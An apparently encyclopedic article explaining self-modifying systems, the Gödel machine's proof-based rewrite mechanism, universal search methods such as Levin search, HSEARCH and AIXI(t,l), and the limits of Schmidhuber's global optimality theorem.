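# Self-modifying agents, the Gödel machine, and whether closed systems stay bounded

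## What does it mean for a system to contain the rule that changes it?

A self-modifying system stores in its own memory the instructions that direct its behaviour, and it can rewrite them while it runs. Ordinary computers already allow this, because program and data sit in the same memory and one instruction may overwrite another. The best-known theoretical design is the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 paper on the limits of proof used formulas that refer to themselves.

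People have long asked whether such systems can outgrow their starting point when nothing enters from outside. The answer depends on how we define growth and a few other terms.

### State, transition function and stored program

The *state* of a system, written s, is everything that can vary inside it at one moment, its stored program included. The *transition function*, written F, is the fixed map that takes the present state, together with any input, to the next state. The hardware in Schmidhuber's design runs in discrete cycles and obeys

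s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1)),

where Env is the state of the environment. The *modifiable program*, p, is the part of s that directs behaviour and that the system can rewrite. In a Gödel machine p shares the state with a clock, an input variable and an output variable, and a rewrite may alter all of the state except what the hardware reserves for itself, such as the clock and the input. F lies outside the state altogether. If the hardware is a Turing machine (the standard abstract computer, a finite control unit that reads and writes symbols on a tape), F is the look-up table that fixes what the control unit does for each combination of internal condition and symbol.

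A *closed system* receives no data, randomness, judgement or hardware from outside after its start, so Env drops out of the equation, leaving s(t) = F(s(t−1)). *External input* is anything that enters after the start and that the system did not compute from its own state. Schmidhuber mostly had open systems in mind, such as a robot with a continual stream of sensor readings, but his framework also covers problems given in full at the start. For example, a Gödel machine on deterministic hardware is closed if it receives only a large integer to factorise at the start. Whether a system is closed also depends on where one draws its boundary. When developers retrain a language model on new data, external input changes the model, but part of that change is internal if the boundary includes the training equipment. The *reachable states* are those the system can get to from a given start under F.

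A stored program can rewrite itself under a fixed F because its instructions sit in the same memory as its data. The processor repeats one cycle of reading the instruction at the current address, carrying it out, and moving to the next address. The instruction "write 7 at address 40" has the same effect whether address 40 holds a price or the next instruction. If it holds the next instruction, the write changes the program while the processor's cycle stays the same.

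Turing (1950) treated this as an apparent paradox about machines that learn. A machine's rules should completely describe how it will react, whatever its history, so they cannot change over time, yet learning seems to change them. Turing replied that learning changes only more modest rules, which have "only an ephemeral validity", and he compared them to the Constitution of the United States without explaining the parallel. Presumably statutes change under a constitution as p changes under F, although the Constitution also contains a procedure for its own amendment and F does not.

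### A machine with two rules

One toy example is a machine whose state is a pair (d, r), where d is a datum from 0 to 3 and r is a single rule bit. When r = 0 the machine adds 1 to d, and when r = 1 it subtracts 1. Whenever the new d is 0 or 3, r flips. In symbols, F sends (d, r) to (d′, r′), where d′ = d + 1 − 2r, and r′ = 1 − r if d′ is 0 or 3, and r′ = r otherwise.

| Step | State (d, r) | Operation | New d | r flips? |
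|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | add 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | (1, 0) | add 1 | 2 | no |
| 2 | (2, 0) | add 1 | 3 | yes |
| 3 | (3, 1) | subtract 1 | 2 | no |
| 4 | (2, 1) | subtract 1 | 1 | no |
| 5 | (1, 1) | subtract 1 | 0 | yes |
| 6 | (0, 0) | add 1 | 1 | no |

From (0, 0), the data run 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and then repeat, with period 6. The machine never reaches the other two possible pairs, (3, 0) and (0, 1), from this start. The rule as stated would change d to 4 in the first and to −1 in the second, so a designer would have to add a clause for them.

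One fixed rule governs the pair, but an observer who sees only d will conclude that the machine changes its rule, because d sometimes goes from 1 to 2 and sometimes from 1 to 0.

The British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby spent years on this ambiguity. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, Ashby (1947) noted that many people denied a machine could be determinate and still spontaneously change its internal organisation, yet the nervous system appeared to do both. According to Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* (2025), his solution was to let some variables be step functions of the others. These variables hold one value for a stretch and then jump, as r does, so the organisation appears to change.

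Fifteen years later Ashby reached a harsher conclusion, that no system can change its own organisation. By "organisation" he meant the rule that takes present states to future ones. As Shalizi's page presents the argument, if the rule depends on the state, then the system's real rule is different from the one first written down, and it does not change. If the rule depends on an outside input, the organisation does change, but the system has not changed it by itself. If the input device is then counted as part of the system, the first case applies again. According to Jeffrey Goldstein's introduction to a reprint of Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), Ashby thought novelty came from random changes. In his homeostat, a model of an adaptive organism, an upper level reset the connections of the lower level at random whenever a vital variable left its safe range. By the definitions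 above, such a reset is external input if the randomness comes from outside, and ordinary computation if the machine carries its own list of "random" numbers.

Ashby's argument is valid, but a fixed F does not obviously limit what p may come to do. The toy machine's F spells out both of its rules in advance, but a universal Turing machine, whose F is also a short table, will run any program that appears on its tape, including programs that no designer wrote down.

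### How a program can hold its own description

The rule bit r changes without any description of the machine. But a system that reasons about a rewrite before making it needs such a description. This seems to lead to an infinite regress, because if a program contains its full text, that text must contain the text again, and so on.

The way out is for the program to compute its text instead of storing it whole. A self-printing program, which programmers call a quine, does this in the smallest possible space. In English it might read:

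> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction writes out that same line. The words inside the quotation marks make up only about half of the line, but they are used twice, once as an instruction and once as raw text. The same trick works in real programming languages. In *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, Fenner (2024) mentions an 80-character version in C.

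Printing is only one use of a self-description. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s that the trick works for every computable task. In plain words, whatever a program could do if someone handed it a copy of its own text, some program can do without that help. In symbols, for every program A there is a program R such that, for every input w,

R(w) = A(⟨R⟩, w).

This is Kleene's recursion theorem, where ⟨R⟩ is the text of R and the equals sign means that both sides give the same result or both run forever.

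Given a program A, Fenner's proof constructs a program B that takes the text of any program M and writes the text of a new program: "On input w, run M on M's own text and call the result r; then run A on r and w." B always finishes because it only writes this text and never runs it. Running B on its own text produces the program R: "On input w, run B on B's own text and call the result r; then run A on r and w." R's first step repeats the computation that produced R, so r is R's own text, ⟨R⟩, and R then runs A on ⟨R⟩ and w. Fenner stresses that no machine begins with its description on its tape; R builds its description during the first part of its run. An infinite regress would arise only if a program *ran* its own text unconditionally, since each copy would then rebuild the text and start another copy, and none would finish.

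Hartley Rogers later gave the theorem an equivalent form that bears more directly on self-modification. For every computable function f there is a program R that behaves like f(R). Read f as an automatic editor, one that takes in any program and puts out a revised one. Then every such editor, however ingenious, leaves the behaviour of at least one program as it was. (It may still make that program faster, since "behaviour" here covers only the eventual result.)

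A Gödel machine must prove things about its own hardware and initial code, p, so p has to contain a description of both. Schmidhuber calls this "no fundamental problem" because software may include a program that prints the software.

### What stays fixed

A system can contain a description of a rule without being able to change the rule. A rule is *effective* if it determines what the system does next, *represented* if the system's state contains a description of it, and *causally accessible* if the system's own operation can alter it. The toy machine's r is effective and accessible, but nothing in the machine describes it. In a Gödel machine, p initially has all three properties. F is effective, and the machine's axioms represent it in detail, but no rewrite can change it. Similarly, a complete wiring diagram of someone's own brain would not by itself let them change a single synapse. By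 contrast, in 3-LISP, a programming language that Brian Cantwell Smith designed in the 1980s, a running program can obtain a description of its own interpreter's workings, edit it, and continue under the edited version.

Systems also differ in how deep their changes go. A system may revise a working rule, the procedure by which it revises rules, or the criterion by which it judges revisions. Even when it revises the criterion, some criterion must stay fixed while the change is judged. Suppose a system replaces its criterion N with a new one, N′. If it approved the change using N, then N′ rests on the authority of N. If it used a third criterion, that one stayed fixed during the judgement. That criterion may be changed next, but only under one that stays fixed while that change is judged. This fixed core is weaker than F because it need only last for one judgement, whereas F lasts for the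 life of the system. The argument applies only to changes that something evaluates. The toy machine flips r without judging anything, and its only fixed core is F.

Perrier (2026) makes a related but more abstract argument in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*. He claims that modification is always relative to a "supplement" outside the operation that does the modifying. He represents updating, discrimination and self-representation as operators in an algebra, and identifies the supplement with the operators that commute with the update, meaning that the result is the same whether they are applied before or after it. When self-modification extends to the supplement too, he argues, the classical structure of self-reference collapses. That would matter for a system with no hardwired layer. A program on a digital computer cannot change F, so the collapse could affect at most its criteria and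 its description of itself.

### Five senses of "bounded"

A fixed core does not by itself make a system bounded. "Bounded" can refer to the number of possible states, the states the system visits, the theorems it can prove, the information it holds, or its ability at some task, and knowing whether a system is bounded in one sense does not settle whether it is bounded in the others.

The toy machine, with its two spare pairs, has eight possible states and visits six. If a system has finitely many possible states, it can visit only finitely many, but a system with infinitely many possible states may visit finitely or infinitely many. A Turing machine with an endless tape has infinitely many possible states, but it visits only a handful if its program flips one symbol back and forth. If its program counts upward instead, the machine never repeats a state, even though it is closed.

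That machine can also list every theorem that follows from a fixed set of axioms. New states and new theorems appear forever, but the axioms determine from the start which statements can appear, and some true statements never do. Fenner derives the existence of these missing truths from the recursion theorem. Let R be a program that searches for a proof, from the given axioms, of the statement "R runs forever", and halts if it finds one. If such a proof exists, R halts, so the proved statement is false. If the theory is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, then no such proof exists, R runs forever, and the statement is true but unprovable.

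A system can keep reaching new states while gaining very little information. After a billion steps, the counting machine holds a number it has never held before, but anyone could reproduce its whole state from the short program and the step count. The usual measure of information here is Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string. By that measure, the billionth state contains only slightly more information than the first.

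A system can become more capable without receiving new information from outside. A program that starts with the rules of chess and works out, position by position, which endgames are wins will play better after a week than on its first day, although the rules had already determined every result it finds. A system can also gain information without becoming more capable. A device that records outside coin tosses gains about one bit with each fair toss but gets no better at chess. Whether limits on what a system can prove also limit how much it can improve depends on its design. Unprovable statements of arithmetic don't hinder the chess program. A Gödel machine, however, must pass over any improvement it cannot prove useful, so limits on what it can prove also limit how it can rewrite itself. Schmidhuber concedes that this is true even with unlimited computing power.

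## How does a Gödel machine decide to rewrite itself?

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One works on the machine's task, and the other looks for a proof that some rewrite of the code would bring more reward than leaving the code alone. The code stays as the designer wrote it until the search finds such a proof. So "bounded" here means limited by which theorems can be proved, and the machine must also find its proof within its lifetime. The fifth version of Schmidhuber's paper, from December 2006, gives the full design.

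### The parts of the machine

The main parts of the state s are four named strings. The clock, *time*, starts at 1, and the hardware raises it by one each cycle. The string *x* holds the latest input and changes only after a program executes an instruction that requests input. The string *y* holds the output, which may affect later inputs, for instance by steering a robot. The modifiable program, *p*, initially consists of a problem solver called e(1), which deals with the environment, and a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites. The problem solver need not be good and can be an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards.

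The goal is to maximise a utility function, u, which the designer supplies. Schmidhuber's standard example is the expected sum of future rewards:

u(s, Env) = Eμ[ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

Here Env is the state of the environment, r(τ) is the reward in cycle τ, T is the machine's last cycle, and Eμ is the expected value when the environment responds according to the probability distribution μ. The designer may know only that μ belongs to some set M of candidates. Because the machine has a finite number of cycles, its utility depends on the time it spends on proofs as well as the results of its actions. Other utility formulas are possible, such as one that counts only the worst case. For a mathematical task, the reward can be as simple as 1/t, where t is the time the machine needs to settle a conjecture.

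### What the machine knows at the start

A proof that a rewrite raises u needs premises about the hardware, the program and the world. The initial program, p(1), supplies these premises as six kinds of axiom.

| Kind of axiom | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How the state changes in one cycle | The instruction pointer goes up by 1 as long as bit 65 is 0 and the pointer has not reached its maximum |
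| Reward | The value of inputs, and the costs of computing and acting | Total reward rises by 3 whenever an input sets bits 17 and 18 to 11 |
| Environment | How the environment can respond | The current input always identifies the environment's state |
| Uncertainty and string manipulation | Arithmetic, calculus, probability, statistics, operations on strings | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 |
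| Initial state | The contents of s(1), including p(1) | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 at time 1 |
| Utility | The overall goal | u is the expected sum of rewards from now until T |

The initial-state axioms use the self-printing trick to include the program's own text, so its proofs can refer to it. Together with the hardware axioms, they make it possible to prove what the program, including its proof searcher, will do next. The axioms about the environment and probability extend this to uncertain events. One of Schmidhuber's sample theorems has the form "if certain bits of the state and the input have given values now, then with probability above 99.8%, the input will contain 011011 at some cycle within the next 15,597."

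The proof that a rewrite is useful is only reliable if the axioms are true. If the hardware occasionally flips a bit and the axioms describe perfect hardware, the machine can prove a rewrite useful when it is harmful. Schmidhuber recognises that physical hardware makes errors and suggests that a realistic machine would also reason about its own hardware in probabilities. Its theorems would then hold only with some stated probability.

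### Six instructions for building a proof

The proof searcher tests *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs. Going through all possible proofs in order of length would take time exponential in the length of the proof, but a long proof can often be generated by a short program. For example, a proof with a thousand similar cases fills many pages, but a loop of a few lines can generate it.

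A proof technique can read any part of the state but can write to very little of it. A storage diagram in Schmidhuber (2009), *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, separates what proof techniques may write, what the rewriting program may write and what only the hardware may write. Techniques can write temporary results to a scratch area and can fill two strings: *switchprog*, which holds the program that would carry out the proposed rewrite, and *proof*, which holds the theorems proved so far. The searcher empties the scratch area and *proof* before each new test. Techniques also have six special instructions, which they might use in the following order.

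The instruction *set-switchprog(m, n)* copies bits m to n of the scratch area into *switchprog*. The design does not require this instruction to run first, but a proof about a rewrite has to refer to a specific rewrite.

*get-axiom(n)* adds the nth axiom to the proof.

*state2theorem(m, n)* reads bits m to n of the state and appends a theorem that gives their contents at a particular time. In Schmidhuber's example, a technique calls state2theorem(6, 9) at cycle 7,770,000 and gets the theorem that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at cycle 7,775,555. The machine spends the 5,555 cycles in between on a preliminary check and on reading the clock, which keeps advancing while it is read.

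The preliminary check is necessary because some parts of the state change while the instruction reads them. The instruction pointer changes with every step of the reading routine, and the routine's temporary variables may change too. If the requested bits might change during reading, state2theorem has no effect. The hardware could help by periodically saving a copy of its fast-changing variables. A technique can also sometimes deduce a value it cannot observe by analysing the code that produces it, although Schmidhuber acknowledges that some values may be impossible to observe or deduce.

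A Gödel machine uses the state2theorem instruction to bring inputs from its environment into proofs. In a closed system on deterministic hardware, the axioms about the hardware and the initial state imply every theorem the instruction could produce. Using it can still save time, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does.

The instruction *apply-rule(k, m, n)* applies the kth inference rule to the mth and nth theorems in the proof and appends the result. For example, modus ponens derives B from A and "if A then B". If the rule does not apply to the two theorems, the machine stops the proof technique.

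*delete-theorem(m)* erases a theorem to free storage, so the proof can no longer use it. Schmidhuber's shorter account in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (2005) includes only the other five instructions.

The machine accepts or rejects a proposed self-modification by running *check()*, which tests whether the proof has reached its goal and, if so, starts the rewrite.

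A technique can add lines to the proof only by using get-axiom, state2theorem or apply-rule. Every line is therefore an axiom, an observation or a valid inference, so the machine needs no separate proof checker.

### The target theorem

The goal is a *target theorem*, which has the following form for some cycle t₁:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1'), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '0'), Env(t₁)].

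*Switchbit* is a single bit of the state that starts at 0. The expression s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1') means the state at t₁ with that bit set to 1 and everything else unchanged. The theorem compares this state with the one in which the bit stays 0. The machine runs *switchprog* if the bit is 1, and otherwise continues to run p, which keeps searching for other rewrites. The right-hand side already includes the value of whatever that search would find later, and Schmidhuber's theorem that every rewrite is globally optimal depends on this.

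On deterministic hardware only one of the two states will ever occur, but they can still be compared because u assigns a value to any state, whether or not the machine reaches it. The theorem could not safely use the ordinary "if … then" of logic instead. The statement "if switchbit is 0 at t₁, utility will be terrible" is automatically true whenever the bit is going to be 1, so a proof that the machine will switch would also count as a proof that not switching is terrible.

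The theorem has to refer to a future cycle because the machine's state changes while it compares the last line of the proof with the required form and sets the bit. A theorem about the state when the proof ended would no longer describe the machine by the time it rewrites itself.

check() first tests whether the last line has the form of a target theorem. It then works out whether enough time remains to set switchbit before the clock reaches t₁. If not, it exits and nothing changes. Otherwise, it sets switchbit to 1, reads the clock repeatedly until t₁ has passed, and transfers control to *switchprog*. No other instruction can set the bit or start *switchprog*. Once running, *switchprog* may rewrite anything outside the hardware's reserved variables.

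Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine rewrites itself as soon as it can prove that the change will do no harm. This matters when the machine can't prove that a harmless change would bring a gain. For example, a faster search for a proof of a conjecture gains nothing if no proof exists, so the strict version may require the machine to show first that the search has some chance of success.

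### One rewrite from start to finish

Schmidhuber says a rewrite may be easy to justify if, for example, it doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. He gives no figures, so the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a machine must factorise a large integer and receives a reward of 1/t if it outputs the factors at cycle t. Its program runs in rounds of 1,000 cycles, with 400 for the problem solver and 600 for the proof searcher. A subroutine, Q, takes 200 of the proof searcher's 600 cycles. A proof technique has generated new code, Q′, that does the same job in 100. Copying Q′ over Q would take 5,000 cycles.

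The technique writes the copying program in the scratch area and calls set-switchprog. It then uses get-axiom to fetch the initial-state axioms that give the text of Q, the hardware axioms for the instructions that Q and Q′ use, and the axioms about reward and utility. It calls state2theorem to record that *switchprog* now holds the copying program.

From these premises, repeated use of apply-rule proves that Q and Q′ always return the same answer, that Q takes 200 cycles and Q′ takes 100, and that each round after the rewrite will therefore last 900 cycles instead of 1,000. After 50 rounds, the cycles saved make up for the time the rewrite took. If the technique can also prove that the problem solver needs more than 50 further rounds, then the solver will find the factors earlier with the rewrite than without it. An earlier answer makes 1/t larger, which proves the target theorem. The technique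 never has to calculate when the solver will find the factors because, as Schmidhuber points out, a proof needs to establish only which of the two utilities is higher.

Suppose the last line of the proof gives t₁ = 9,000,000, and the technique calls check() at cycle 8,990,000. The line has the right form and enough time remains, so check() sets switchbit to 1, waits for the clock to pass 9,000,000 and transfers control to *switchprog*. This copying program overwrites Q with Q′, sets switchbit back to 0 and returns control to p. The next round takes 900 cycles. If the technique had called check() ten cycles before t₁, the attempt would have failed, and it would have needed a new theorem with a later t₁.

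This sketch leaves out a difficult step. The rewritten machine is behind for the first 50 rounds, until it recovers the 5,000 cycles. Switching could be a mistake if the old searcher would have found something far better than Q′ in that time, so a full proof must rule this out or show that it is too unlikely to matter. The two searches also differ in more than speed, because proof techniques can read the clock and the code of p, and both will be different after the rewrite. Schmidhuber says only that the proof "may be easy", on the grounds that the rewrite takes negligible time compared with the machine's lifetime.

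A rewrite can change much more than one subroutine. The machine might change how it divides time between the problem solver and the proof searcher, or replace the problem solver altogether. If it will run for 100 years and has a hard problem to solve, it might prove that it should spend ten years building faster hardware. If the best policy in its environment is to repeat one rewarding action forever, it may delete the proof searcher.

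### How the first proof searcher divides its time

The machine cannot predict which proof techniques will succeed or how long each will run, and some never halt. The initial searcher, which Schmidhuber calls Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS), therefore gives each technique a little time, then starts again with more.

It begins with a probability P(w) for each technique w. If the programming language has K instructions and w is l(w) instructions long, P(w) can be K^(−l(w)), which gives shorter techniques higher probabilities. This preference is the "bias" in the name. The techniques are *self-delimiting*, meaning that none is the beginning of another, so their probabilities sum to at most 1.

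The search proceeds in phases i = 1, 2, 3, .... In phase i, BIOPS runs each technique w with P(w) ≥ 2^(−i) for at most 2^i × P(w) steps, then undoes the technique's changes to the scratch area. Since the probabilities add up to at most 1, the runs in phase i take at most 2^i steps in total.

In a language with 8 instructions, a technique that is 5 instructions long has probability 8^(−5), or 1/32,768, which is 2^(−15). BIOPS first tries it in phase 15, for a single step, and doubles the allowance with each phase. If the technique needs 1,000 steps to find its proof, it finishes in phase 25, when the allowance rises from 512 steps to 1,024. All 25 phases together take at most 2 + 4 + … + 2^25 steps, or about 67 million. This total leaves out the time spent undoing each run's changes, which is not much longer than the run itself.

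BIOPS may take 67 million steps to find a proof, even if the right technique produces it in 1,000. Most of those steps go to other techniques. Repetition only about doubles the total, because the last phase accounts for about half of it.

Schmidhuber's standard for such a search is *bias-optimality*. A bias-optimal searcher that runs for a total time T_total will find any solution whose running and testing time is at most its probability under P times T_total. If the searcher needs n times as long to guarantee this, it is n-bias-optimal. In the example, the technique's share of the 67 million steps is about 2,048, more than the 1,000 it needed. Bias-optimality concerns only how the searcher divides its time, given P, so a bias-optimal searcher with a poor choice of P can still take longer than the age of the universe to find a solution.

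### What the O() notation hides

Schmidhuber proves that BIOPS has the best possible order of complexity. If some technique w produces proofs of difficulty k in at most f(k) steps, then BIOPS needs at most O(f(k)) steps, where O() means "up to a constant factor". The constant is roughly 1/P(w). Because it does not depend on k, the notation omits it, however large it is.

In the example, 1/P(w) is 32,768, and each further instruction in the technique multiplies it by 8. The following table keeps the running time at 1,000 steps and assumes a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

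| Length of technique | Finishes in phase | Steps in all, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 instructions | 25 | 67 million | 0.07 seconds |
| 10 instructions | 40 | 2.2 trillion | 37 minutes |
| 15 instructions | 55 | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2.3 years |
| 20 instructions | 70 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 75,000 years |

All four rows have the same order of complexity, but for a technique of 167 instructions, a short program by ordinary standards, the factor is 2^501. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber (2004) remarks that constants beyond 2^500 make no sense in this universe.

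A better P shrinks the constant. Schaul and Schmidhuber say in *Towards Practical Universal Search* that the potentially huge slowdown from this constant has kept universal search from much practical use. They propose adding a few powerful instructions specific to the subject, so that useful programs become short and therefore probable. This works because the designer puts knowledge into the search before it starts.

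A searcher can also learn from its earlier successes. The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, keeps each program that has solved a task and spends half of its time on new programs that begin with the latest one. Schmidhuber first trained it on a simple task involving recursion, which took about a third of a day on a personal computer. Within a few more days, it found a program that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for every number of disks up to 30. The program reused earlier code to change the probabilities of the code that came next, which made the search about 1,000 times faster. If a Gödel machine keeps its proof searcher after the first rewrite, the searcher can use OOPS in the same way to look for the next target theorem. The gain depends on the tasks being similar, and the search for the first target theorem has no earlier success to reuse.

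### What earlier universal methods leave fixed

BIOPS applies a method that Levin published in 1973 for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factorising an integer. His universal search runs all programs in parallel, gives a program of length l bits a fraction 2^(−l) of the time, and checks every output until one is right. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* puts the guarantee in one line. If a program A solves the instance x in time T_A(x), then the universal solver U needs at most

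T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × T_A(x),

where ℓ(A) is the length of A. The programs under test can be anything, but the schedule that shares out the time and the procedure that checks the answers stay as they are. Universal search also fails when checking is expensive. To test how much reward a way of life brings, a machine would have to live it to the end, and then it could test only one.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced most of this testing with proof. His algorithm, which Schmidhuber calls HSEARCH, starts from any correct but possibly slow program for a problem and runs three processes at once. The first gets 10% of the time and goes through all proofs, looking for programs that provably solve the same problem within a provable time limit. The second, also with 10%, calculates those limits for the instance at hand. The third uses the remaining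 80% to run whichever program currently has the lowest limit, and restarts with twice as many steps whenever it runs out. If p is any program with a provable time limit t_p(x), HSEARCH finishes within

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p.

The factor of 5 is small. If a much faster way to multiply large matrices could be proved to exist and work, HSEARCH would already match it to within that factor on large enough matrices, without being given the method. The other two constants are far larger. c_p grows as 2 to the power of the length of the proof, and for a proof of 1,000 bits it exceeds 10^302 steps. Hutter calls his bounds for these constants "tremendous" and warns that O() notation can mislead.

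Neither method handles a machine that earns rewards over a whole lifetime. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, does. It weighs all computable environments and picks the action with the highest expected reward, but no computer can run it. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* presents his computable version, AIXI(t,l). Before acting, AIXI(t,l) searches all proofs up to a set length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their expected reward. It discards programs longer than l bits and cuts off any that run for more than t steps in a cycle. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action from the one with the highest estimate. The set-up time grows exponentially with the maximum proof length, and each cycle takes time of order 2^l × t. With l = 100, that could mean running about 10^30 programs for every action.

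| Method | What it searches through | What it can never change | Where the huge cost lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin's universal search | Programs | The time schedule and the answer checker | A factor of 2^l for a solution l bits long |
| HSEARCH | Proofs about programs and their speed | The proof search and the 10/10/80 division of time | A constant exponential in the length of the proof |
| AIXI(t,l) | Proofs that programs do not overrate themselves | The proof search, the limits t and l, and the choice by self-rating | The set-up, and a factor of 2^l in every cycle |
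| Gödel machine | Proofs that a rewrite raises u | The transition function F and the variables that the hardware reserves | A factor of about 1/P(w), until a rewrite reduces it |

Schmidhuber estimates that the constants in the other three methods are typically far more than 10^1000. They are permanent because the part of each method that causes them cannot change. In a Gödel machine, that part is ordinary code inside p, so the machine can rewrite it. The utility function u counts every cycle, so a large constant lowers u, and the statement that a rewrite would remove the constant can be a target theorem.

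HSEARCH or AIXI(t,l) can serve as a Gödel machine's initial problem solver. Suppose the machine starts with AIXI(t,l) in an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever brings the highest possible reward. AIXI(t,l) would earn no reward during its enormous set-up phase. With suitable axioms, there is a short proof that interrupting the set-up to press the lever would earn more reward.

That example works because the axioms almost state the answer. In general, BIOPS has to find the first target theorem, and BIOPS is a form of Levin's search that starts with the same kind of constant. A machine that needs a technique of 20 instructions in the eight-instruction language would take 75,000 years to reach its first chance to speed itself up. Schmidhuber ends his paper with the practical question of which useful theorems the designer should add as axioms so that the initial searcher does not have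 to prove them from scratch.

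## What does the Gödel machine's optimality theorem guarantee?

Once a Gödel machine has proved a target theorem, it rewrites itself without comparing the rewrite with alternatives. The rewrite may even delete the proof searcher, so a machine that accepts a small gain might lose the chance of a much larger one. Schmidhuber addresses this worry with his Global Optimality Theorem (Theorem 4.1). It applies to any utility function u that can be written formally, provided the machine's axioms are consistent. Under these conditions, whenever the machine proves a target theorem and runs *switchprog*, switching now has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different *switchprog* later. The theorem concerns the boundedness of the machine's ability, as measured by u.

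### Why one comparison is enough

The proof relies on the target theorem's comparison between switching to a rewrite now and waiting. A machine that waits keeps searching, so the value of waiting already accounts for every later rewrite and the time the machine would spend finding it. If the machine would soon find a much better rewrite, waiting would be worth more than switching, and the target theorem would be false. Schmidhuber concludes that the searcher could not have proved the theorem in that case.

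For example, suppose a machine earns 1 unit of reward per cycle and has a million cycles left. A small rewrite would delete the proof searcher and raise the reward to 1.01 per cycle. A large rewrite, which the machine has not found yet, would raise the reward to 10 per cycle.

| Proof searcher | Finds the large rewrite after | Value of waiting | Value of the small rewrite now | Is the target theorem true? |
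|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1,000 cycles | 9,991,000 | 1,010,000 | No |
| Slow | 2 million cycles | 1,000,000 | 1,010,000 | Yes |

With the fast searcher, the machine should wait. But if the small rewrite kept the searcher, the value of switching would also include the large rewrite, and the machine could make both rewrites.

The same argument works for the relaxed target theorem, but the conclusion is only that switching is worth at least as much as waiting. Schmidhuber illustrates the relaxed version with a household agent that finds its fridge empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can still prove that it should set off now, leaving the route and tomorrow's plans for later. A globally optimal rewrite can therefore be very limited.

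### What "globally optimal" is relative to

In the table, the small rewrite is globally optimal for the machine with the slow searcher, although a rewrite almost ten times as good exists. The two machines have the same utility function, axioms and remaining lifetime. A worse proof searcher makes waiting less valuable, so the standard is easier to meet. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the theorem's optimality is relative to the initial proof searcher the designer chooses.

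The result also depends on u, the axioms and the machine's resources. A different u may reverse the ranking of two programs. Stronger axioms may let the machine justify rewrites that it otherwise could not, and a longer lifetime gives it more time to make up for the resources used in a search. A higher u does not mean that the machine can solve new kinds of problem. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes proving that an agent improves under a utility specification from proving that it can decide a task outside the class its resources allow.

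Other optimality results for ideal agents also depend on the designer's choices. Hutter's AIXI gives more weight to environments with shorter programs on a universal Turing machine that the designer picks. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe choices of machine that make AIXI misbehave drastically. They also show that every policy is "Pareto optimal" in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in one. Pareto optimality in this class therefore can't distinguish good policies from bad ones. The Gödel machine's theorem is more informative because it excludes rewrites that are worse than waiting.

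### One level instead of many

The first rewrite may replace the proof searcher itself, and the new searcher might then approve a disastrous second rewrite. Schmidhuber argues that the first target theorem already accounts for this risk, because the value of switching includes everything the new program will do until the end of the machine's life, including later rewrites. For example, a proposed searcher might be twice as fast because it skips the proofs and accepts rewrites at random. The harm from those rewrites lowers the value of switching, and if it outweighs the gain in speed, the target theorem is false.

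This is what Schmidhuber means by saying that all the "meta-levels" collapse into one. A conventional learning system might need a second program to improve its learning algorithm, a third to improve the second, and so on. In a Gödel machine, one proof about u has to cover the effects of a change at every level. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, present a program that simulates and edits its own source code. They claim that it is equivalent to a Gödel machine under a suitable notion of equivalence and therefore inherits the guarantee, which would then hold only under the same conditions.

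The collapse removes the extra programs, but the reasoning they would have done is still necessary. A proof that the new searcher will do no harm must establish something about rewrites that nobody has proposed yet. The easiest way would be to argue that the new searcher will act only on proofs and that whatever it proves is true, but Löb's theorem limits a theory's ability to prove that its own theorems are true.

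### Why consistency is not enough

Schmidhuber infers that switching is better from the machine's proof that it is, assuming only that the axioms are consistent. A consistent theory never proves both a statement and its negation, but it can prove false statements. The standard example uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Gödel showed that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" does not create a contradiction. Yet the enlarged theory proves that a PA proof of 0 = 1 exists, which is false.

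With these axioms, a Gödel machine can rewrite itself in a way that leaves it with no reward. Suppose it has unlimited time and memory, and its environment makes a single offer that expires at t₁. The machine can decline and receive 10, or give up everything else to search for a contradiction in PA and receive 100 when it finds one. The axioms imply that the search will succeed, so the machine proves that switching to the search is worth 100 and waiting is worth 10. It switches, searches forever and receives nothing. Theorem 4.1 requires of u only that it be formalisable, so this machine is a counterexample to the theorem as stated.

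The theorem would be true of every Gödel machine if "higher utility" meant "higher utility according to the axioms". But it would then add little, because check() never starts a rewrite without a proof from the axioms that the rewrite has higher utility.

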